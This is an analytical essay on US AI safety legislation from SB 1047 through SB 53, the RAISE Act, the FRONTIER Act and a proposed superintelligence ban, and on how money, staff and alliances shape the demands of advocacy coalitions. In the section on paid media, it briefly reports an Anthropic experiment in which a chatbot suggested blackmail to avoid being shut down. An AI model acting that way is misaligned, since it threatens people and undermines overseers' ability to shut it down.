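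| Prices | Uniform public price lists | No requirement | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release | Anthropic |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" altered what a developer had to show. The first standard concerned the result, so a developer needed good grounds for thinking that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the second, it needed to have acted as a reasonable person would, which is the usual test in American negligence law.

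Wiener refused some of Anthropic's requests. He kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. He also added provisions that would require developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and let the state fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener saying he had addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders" and made adjustments for the open-source community. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

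In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of California's SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, because they had taken too long to remove unnecessary burdens.

Other critics did not change their positions. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener for the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" with how the bill was built. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate, which had passed the stronger version with only one vote against, then approved the amended bill 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill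 Heads to the Governor*). Opposition in the Senate grew despite the concessions, though they may have prevented larger losses, since lobbying had intensified over the summer.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He even thought that a law for California alone might be justified. He gave three main reasons for refusing this one:

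- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

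Newsom objected that the bill left out small models, but its supporters had added the $100 million threshold, and then the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, largely to reassure small developers. The March version had covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones, which would have addressed part of his complaint, though not the part about specialised models.

His complaint about settings reflects a different view of the main danger. If that danger is an unfair decision about somebody's job or medical care, it makes sense to regulate the places where such decisions happen. Someone worried about a homemade biological weapon cares more about what a model can do, because an ordinary chatbot could help someone make one.

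According to thezvi, the bill would mostly have required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give in his public message. If he vetoed the bill for the reasons he stated, the August concessions were irrelevant to his decision, because none of them dealt with small models or high-risk settings. If he was responding to industry pressure, the concessions had not relieved it. They may still have been necessary to get the bill through the Assembly.

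Newsom promised to keep working on the problem with a group of experts. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and start-up founder who had campaigned against SB 1047, would lead the group.

### What the successors kept

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which an opponent of SB 1047 had helped to design. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic credited Newsom's expert group with the bill's underlying principle, "trust but verify", and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

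SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Wiener kept the 10²⁶ threshold and protection for whistleblowers. He gave up mandatory audits, the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The reporting deadline went from 72 hours to 15 days, the extension Anthropic had asked for in 2024. The deadline is shorter for imminent threats to life.

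The maximum fine fell to $1 million per violation. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, but developers still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

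Illinois legislators took up frontier AI in 2026 with SB 315. In California, two other bills addressed outside checking, which SB 53 had left out. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. The sponsors of SB 1047 had used the threat of liability to encourage safety, whereas SB 813 offered protection from liability as a reward. The reward might attract companies that resisted the threat, but a lenient certifier could protect a careless developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the Assembly committee that toughened SB 1047, proposed in AB 1405 that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on conduct and independence.

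### Washington and the states

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies often favour it because following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty. People who fear extinction might also prefer a federal law, since a model trained in Texas can do damage in California. They disagree about what Congress would have to offer in return for overriding state laws.

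In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, with almost no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Trump tried again that December with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

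*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) lists Newsom, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon among the order's critics. A parent worried about chatbots, a governor protecting his powers and someone who fears human extinction would all lose something if Washington cancelled state laws without replacing them. The order accomplished little at first. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that by May 2026 the Justice Department had set up its task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled.

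Coalitions found it harder to stay united once lawmakers offered a trade. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies built AI, but states could still regulate how people used it. In exchange, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirement would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

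Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, made the split worse. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave child safety laws alone. An ally who had joined the fight over pre-emption to protect children could therefore accept either bill without losing much, while people worried about catastrophe would lose the state laws written to address it.

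In Hashim's account, Anthropic's draft was weaker in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or official standards, so they might compete to offer the least troublesome audit. A judge deciding whether to suspend a model would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving it in use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model, and that state courts and legislatures couldn't suspend one over catastrophic risk. Hashim does prefer Anthropic's provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

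Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes him as calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks later he told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions, according to Common Dreams. He liked Amodei's new legislative principles but predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and challenged it to prove him wrong by backing a bill that put those principles into effect.

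Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and much of this argument is therefore about what counts as strong. Nat Purser, who works for the auditing organisation AVERI, did not reject pre-emption outright, but said that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so tightening the rules would require another act of Congress. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws had been "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

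### A bill to outlaw superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced early in September 2026 and presented on the 23rd. According to their summary, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A company that tried to do so could face dissolution, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

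For less powerful systems, developers would have to pause advanced work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. They would then submit plans to the department before development and need its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.

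Depending on the wording, the permanent ban could apply very soon. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that test. The ban on systems that can deceive people might reach further still, since a model doesn't need to be superintelligent to mislead somebody. (Trump added to the confusion that month by announcing that government documents would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.)

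Some employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill without resigning first. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might turn out either wonderfully or terribly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

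The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, did not endorse Sanders and Casar's bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Sanders and Casar would also seek international agreements, but their domestic pause would begin without waiting for one, and Casar acknowledged that some people objected to pausing first. Alexander and Zvi also disagreed over whether a country should stop before its rivals do.

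| Bill | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Rule out hazardous capabilities or add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's cost, then 30% | Wiener and three sponsoring groups |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Publish and follow a protocol; take reasonable care; undergo audits | The same, but only for harm or an imminent threat | The same, with lukewarm approval from Anthropic |
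| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and risk reports; report incidents | $1 million per violation | Wiener, advocacy groups including Encode, and Anthropic |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, its authors |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | The most powerful models and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; undergo audits every six months | $1 million per violation per day | A Republican and a Democrat in the House |
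| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and its precursors; a pause for other advanced AI | Stop; later, get approval before release | Dissolution; 20 years in prison | Leading progressives and some AI company employees |

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victory gave them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict AI law would still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

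No federal law on frontier AI had passed by the start of December. The existing bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, the Republican who had made the bill bipartisan, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build more advanced AI. These changes would bring the bill closer to what many safety groups had asked for.

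Casar repeated his call for a ban on the day Amodei published his five principles. He and Sanders had wanted their bill to be a priority if Democrats won, but that didn't make it a priority for the party's leaders. Democrats hadn't settled who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lau and colleagues expect the states to move faster than Congress.

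### A base to build on, or a retreat?

Supporters of gradual change can see this history as progress. In their view, SB 1047 failed because it would have required too much at once, and SB 53 succeeded because it required less. Companies then got used to publishing safety frameworks, and legislators elsewhere had a text to copy. The Obernolte–Trahan draft used SB 53's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe, and added the audits that SB 53 lacked. The definition's limits of 50 people and $1 billion later appeared in Anthropic's draft.

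Critics see the same events as a series of surrenders. Wiener removed from SB 1047 much of what the companies disliked, but most of them still opposed it. SB 53 then left out audits, the duty of reasonable care and any power to stop a dangerous release. When New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, Hochul could insist on following California's weaker law. Anthropic's draft bill also borrowed language from California, according to Baker Botts, and would have made it harder to stop a dangerous model.

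The borrowed wording can't settle the argument, because legislators used California's text both to strengthen federal proposals and to weaken a state one. Whether the abandoned provisions return matters more. Audits have returned, at least in proposals. Amodei's principles include a government power to block a release, and his company's draft bill includes a narrow form of it, but no American legislature had enacted it by December 2026. If Congress or several states adopt that power over the next few years using the definitions and offices that SB 53 created, the gradualists will have a good case.

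Even then, the events of 2026 would complicate the comparison. After the Hugging Face attack and the employees' warnings, politicians who had never mentioned SB 53 began asking for rules. A researcher could compare states that already had a narrow law with similar states that had none. If both groups passed equally strong laws after the attack, the earlier laws probably contributed little to the later ones. But very few states already had a narrow law, and California and New York differ from most others in size, politics and the importance of their technology industries.

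Evidence about the opponents would help test the claim that concessions win nobody over. Letters and lobbying records from before and after 15 August 2024 could show which companies reduced their opposition and which found new objections. Interviews with legislators could establish whether the amendments gained votes in the Assembly, where Wiener most needed them. Newsom's former staff might know whether any version of the bill could have avoided a veto.

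Amodei complained that the sponsors made their concessions too late, which suggests another explanation. Requirements such as uniform prices had little to do with catastrophe, but they gave more companies a reason to organise against SB 1047, and by the time Wiener removed them, the opposition no longer depended on them. SB 53 was narrow from the start and passed. This fits the record fairly well, but it would be a reason to leave out unrelated provisions rather than to give up the power to stop a dangerous model.

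The critics have the better case for 2024, since the concessions won neither the governor's signature nor the support of most large companies. The most promising test for the period since is the rewritten FRONTIER Act. If it becomes law with audits and leaves stronger state laws in place, SB 53 will have served as a base. If the final text brings back the freeze on state laws and lets the audits expire, people who accepted SB 53 as a first step will have lost that too.

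## How do money, staff and allies change what a coalition asks for?

Bargaining over a bill can take months, so somebody has to pay the negotiators. The groups that negotiated over SB 1047 had staff, donors and a friendly senator, any of which can affect what a group asks for. A donor may dislike a demand, a lobbyist may drop it to stay on good terms with an official, and new allies may bring demands of their own.

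### Offices and paid staff

Sociologists once expected movement organisations to become more cautious as they got older. In their model, taken from Max Weber and Robert Michels, paid leaders gradually take control of an organisation and then avoid risks because they want it to survive, want to avoid provoking powerful people, and want to protect their careers.

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disputed this in a 1966 article that drew on published studies of national organisations. They argued that growing cautious was only one possibility. Depending on its structure and surroundings, an organisation might also split, merge, disappear, or become more radical or more democratic. Garner and Zald (2012) recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that the article grew out of an exam answer Ash (later Garner) wrote for Zald's seminar.

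Zald and Ash also distinguished inclusive organisations, which ask little of members and let them join other groups, from exclusive ones, which put recruits through a long trial period and demand loyalty to strict principles. They expected exclusive organisations to split more often. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) explain in *Infighting and Insurrection* that members who are not allowed to divide their loyalties sometimes prefer to leave. When researchers checked nine of Zald and Ash's propositions against two small anti-pornography campaigns, most held up, though the leaders' outlook and how specific the goal was also made a difference.

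Suzanne Staggenborg studied how paid staff change an organisation by following American abortion-rights groups over time. According to the lecture notes *Organizational Issues* (2014), her 1988 study found that the people who start such groups differ from the professionals who later run them. Professionals tend to introduce membership lists, voting rules and formal governance, which help a group survive lean years. They also favour established tactics such as lobbying, and they make coalitions easier, probably because they have time to attend meetings.

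A change of tactics can lead to a change of demand, since a lobbyist needs something a legislator could vote for this year. But Staggenborg studied only one movement, and professionals were only part of it. *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the US abortion conflict* attributes much of the early movement's success to the variety of its supporters and tactics. The tactics ranged from litigation to referring women to doctors, and feminists in Chicago performed abortions themselves.

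Researchers have argued about whether paid staff discourage, replace or help volunteers. In *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, Kleidman (1994) compared the umbrella organisations of three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986, using their records, interviews and his own observations as an activist in the last campaign. He found a mixture of these effects in each campaign. For example, staff might train volunteers in one kind of work while discouraging another that didn't fit the staff's plans.

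ControlAI fits poorly with the expectation that paid staff moderate a group's demands. Its employees spent sixteen months briefing British parliamentarians, a highly institutional tactic, and the group's demand went from binding regulation to a ban.

### Gamson's 53 groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson tried to measure what makes protest groups succeed, using a sample of 53 American groups that had challenged powerful opponents between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its people, and whether those people gained what the group wanted for them. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither, and six won gains without being accepted. The other five were accepted but won no gains, an outcome Gamson called co-optation. An AI safety group might be co-opted in this sense if officials invited it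 to every consultation but never adopted its proposals.

Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that wanted to displace their opponents almost always failed. A ban on superintelligence is hard to classify because it is a single demand but would come close to displacing companies such as OpenAI, which would have to give up their main ambition.

Gamson also found that groups with a central, hierarchical authority were better at avoiding splits, and that groups that split were more likely to fail. Later studies also linked loose structures to splits. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* cites Frederick Miller's work on Students for a Democratic Society, a leading group in the movement against the Vietnam War. Miller found that the group encouraged all its members to take part in decisions and could no longer manage their disagreements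 once it had grown. Gary Downey reached a similar conclusion about the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power.

Selva-Radov's *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* reports that Steedly and Foley reanalysed Gamson's data in 1979 and found that alliances with non-rival groups were among the best predictors of success. A year later Jack Goldstone argued from the same data that a group's organisation mattered little once he set aside the groups that wanted to displace their opponents. Most of the remaining groups eventually succeeded, often during a national crisis.

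Ghaziani and Kretschmer criticise Gamson for counting only formal splits as conflict, which means his data can't show whether lesser quarrels harm a group. Members may also leave because their group is already failing. The sample of 53 groups over nearly a century and a half is too small to separate many causes at once, so the finding about single demands is best treated as a plausible pattern.

### Splitting under pressure, and after success

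In 1997 Deborah Balser compared schisms in the American Federation of Labor, the civil rights movement's Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the radical environmental group Earth First! and Students for a Democratic Society. She looked for causes outside the organisations and found that splits could follow from changes in political opportunities, government repression, resources and relations with other organisations.

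When Students for a Democratic Society faced shrinking political opportunities, one wing became more willing to use violence, while another thought violence would drive away the public. A loosely organised group can often tolerate such a difference in calm times because each faction does what it likes. Under pressure, the factions have to agree on a response, and some can't. All four organisations in Balser's comparison split, so it can't show how many others came under the same pressure and stayed together.

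Kretschmer points out that growth can also expose divisions. When money and recruits are plentiful, dissatisfied members can more easily leave and start their own group. Newcomers may also outnumber the founders. American peace groups dominated the early anti-nuclear movement, and in 1977 activists formed an umbrella coalition called Mobilization for Survival. Local environmental groups soon became its majority and attracted more press coverage than the peace groups. They got the coalition, which had focused on weapons, to oppose nuclear power too. Allies in government can cause a different problem. In the nuclear freeze campaign, moderates kept their demands modest to please elected officials.

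When a movement wins a goal, the people who wanted only that leave. The rest must choose the next goal and may discover that they never agreed about it. Anthropic and Encode, for example, both backed SB 53 but disagreed a year later about what a federal law should contain.

Taking specific positions can narrow a group's membership. Ghaziani and Kretschmer report that the National Organization for Women, in its early years, lost conservative members from Ohio when it endorsed abortion rights. It then lost members with ties to labour unions when it backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have invalidated special protections for working women. The Ohio members founded the Women's Equity Action League, where women who were uneasy about abortion could still campaign for equality, so the wider movement may have lost very few members.

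### Money for research and access

Until recently, donors worried about AI mostly paid for influence with experts and officials. Over about a decade, wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The most influential donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The people whose training they funded went on to work at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

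Moskovitz gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon's fellows worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

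A donor who pays for a fellowship on a committee's staff can affect policy without telling the fellow what to think. Committee staff help decide which experts testify and whose draft the members read first. A fellow who learned about AI from people who worry about extinction is likely to know their experts and drafts.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what this inside strategy achieved. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order included transparency rules, Britain set up the AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Act required some testing and disclosure. Donald Trump then rescinded the executive order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Few voters had asked for the order or the law, so politicians risked little by undoing or weakening it.

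Many AI safety groups resemble what in 1973 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald called professional movement organisations, in which paid staff raise money instead of recruiting volunteers. Such a group can change its demands quickly because it has no large membership to persuade. But it depends on its donors, and may lose them if it asks for something they dislike.

Access can also make people reluctant to offend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a real risk of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and unwilling to propose solutions that would hurt those companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Political committees backed by Anthropic's rivals accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour the company.

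### Paying for an audience

By 2026 some of this money was going into public campaigns. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required its fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Fellows could meet that requirement with videos about automation at work, without mentioning extinction.

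View counts are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Paid creators don't always share their sponsor's view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took several views seriously.

Creators also learn from their audiences. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz found a more lurid detail in the company's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views. A campaign that pays for attention has an incentive to favour the messages that attract the most, and explanations of licensing thresholds are probably not among them.

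### AI money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed the launch of Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. The network's stated aim was to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who weren't. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Meta also backed super PACs, and David Sacks started one after leaving his job as White House AI adviser.

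On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, had founded the effort. The gift was large for AI safety advocacy, but only about a seventh of what Leading the Future claimed.

AI company money therefore supported both sides. One side wanted fewer rules, and the largest publicly known gift to the other came from a company that wanted some rules but opposed a pause. A candidate who supported Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence could not count on money from either side. Such money can narrow the range of demands without changing anyone's mind, because politicians who favour audits have a rich potential ally that those who favour a ban may lack.

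The Democrats' victory in November doesn't show which side spent its money better, since both networks aimed to support candidates from both parties. A high win rate wouldn't prove much either, because committees like to back people who were going to win anyway. A better test would compare similar districts with and without heavy spending. Even that would miss legislators who were never attacked but kept quiet about AI because they had seen what happened to a colleague.

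Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money has done harm on both sides by polarising the field. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it, while the technology's effects on civil rights got too little attention.

### The case against a mass movement

If the industry can outspend its critics, they might try to recruit more supporters than it has. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that this would be a mistake, even from the point of view of people worried about catastrophe.

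He notes that most people who want AI regulated want it for reasons other than fear of losing control of a superintelligence. To draw a large crowd, organisers would have to appeal to people worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of tech companies. Those concerns are easier to understand and to turn into demands, so they could come to dominate the movement. Politicians could then satisfy the protesters with a law that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

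Leicht also thinks a popular movement needs a stable demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Members come to judge success by whether the demand is met, and may treat any change to it as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Extinction risk can't be tracked that way, so leaders would struggle to prove that it was time to change the demand.

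His third worry is that paid organising would discredit support that already exists. When senators voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, they believed that voters' anger at the idea was spontaneous. If opponents could have traced the anger to a few donors, senators might have dismissed it. Radical protesters could also embarrass the experts who negotiate with officials.

Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists, workers or parents. He cites Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

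Leicht's argument has only partly held up. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would make little sense now, as he said. But he gave thresholds of about 10²⁵ operations as another demand that technology had overtaken, and Anthropic used that number in its June 2026 proposal, combined with a test of a company's revenue or spending. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no overarching policy goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, which is at least as ambitious and doesn't need rewriting with each new model. Leicht might reply that the ban is the sort of intractable demand he expected.

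Two incidents showed that the risk of embarrassment was real. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

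### The case for wider alliances

Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement would never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allied itself with larger constituencies. He argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and that its contents will depend on which organised groups take part.

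There is some evidence for his view. Many people are angry about AI, but few of them are angry because it might cause extinction. In an NBC News poll, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the federal immigration police. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. The protest in San Francisco that asked companies for a mutual promise to pause drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

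McCoy calls job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres symptoms of a single disease, which is that a few billionaires answer to nobody. Sherman makes a similar argument. He cares most about preventing extinction but is willing to take "side roads" towards that goal. A parent who joins because of what a chatbot told her son may later accept that companies shouldn't build systems they can't control.

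The alliance can also fail as soon as it faces a practical question. Suppose residents oppose a data centre because it will be noisy and use too much water. If the company moves it to the next county, the residents have won, but their ally who fears superintelligence has gained a short delay at most. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, worries that people with a poor understanding of the issue would overwhelm a broad alliance. He cited data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides can't agree on.

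Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement coped with its disagreements because its members shared one overall goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She wasn't sure that AI's critics could find a similar goal. Screenwriters who strike over AI clauses and researchers who write about superintelligence don't yet share one. PauseAI's American branch tries to solve this by welcoming people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its proposed solution. Sunstein's agreements on endangered species likewise join people who support the same policy for different reasons.

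By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had persuaded Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank to endorse the same declaration of priorities for AI policy. These endorsers don't necessarily share the institute's fear of extinction.

Leicht says PauseAI's contribution to the 99-to-1 vote was tiny compared with the campaign Bannon led. The vote is good evidence that other constituencies bring votes, but weaker evidence that they will help pass a safety law, because they only had to agree on what to stop. The federal bills that followed spared state laws on child safety but not those on catastrophic risk.

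McCoy can reply that the safety groups would have done even worse alone. That is probably true of a vote in Congress. Leicht's argument is stronger for technical rules that few voters will read, such as those on what an evaluator has to test.

### Do donors choose the policies?

Donors can shape a movement's demands in two ways. They can lead groups to change position, perhaps without asking them to, because staff can guess what will get a grant. They can also fund groups that already agree with them, which can change the movement a great deal without putting pressure on anyone.

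Suppose a movement has ten groups with four staff each. Five groups want audits and five want a ban, so half of the 40 staff push for a ban. A donor who favors audits then pays for 20 more staff at the groups that want audits. Now only a third of the movement's staff push for a ban, although nobody has changed their mind. Officials will meet more people who ask for audits, and may conclude that this is what the movement wants.

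In the best-known study of this question, published in 1986, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined records of foundation grants with newspaper reports of protests in the American civil rights movement. The money followed the protests, and most of it went to moderate, professional organisations. Jenkins and Eckert called this channelling and thought it had made the movement as a whole more moderate. But funders also gave to some groups they knew to be militant, apparently to support them, and according to *Organizational Issues* the money didn't seem to distract the movement from its more militant Black Power agenda. The case suggests that foundations mostly chose among existing positions, and that their choices had the most effect on which groups could keep going.

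In AI, one way to check donors for self-interest is to compare their investments with the policies they fund. A licensing scheme might protect the value of Anthropic's shares, while a ban on the most advanced systems would probably destroy a good part of it. If money drove the grants, investors in Anthropic should fund groups that want licensing and avoid those that want a ban. But Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has called for both a pause and a ban, and has long supported MIRI, which wants the strictest policy of all.

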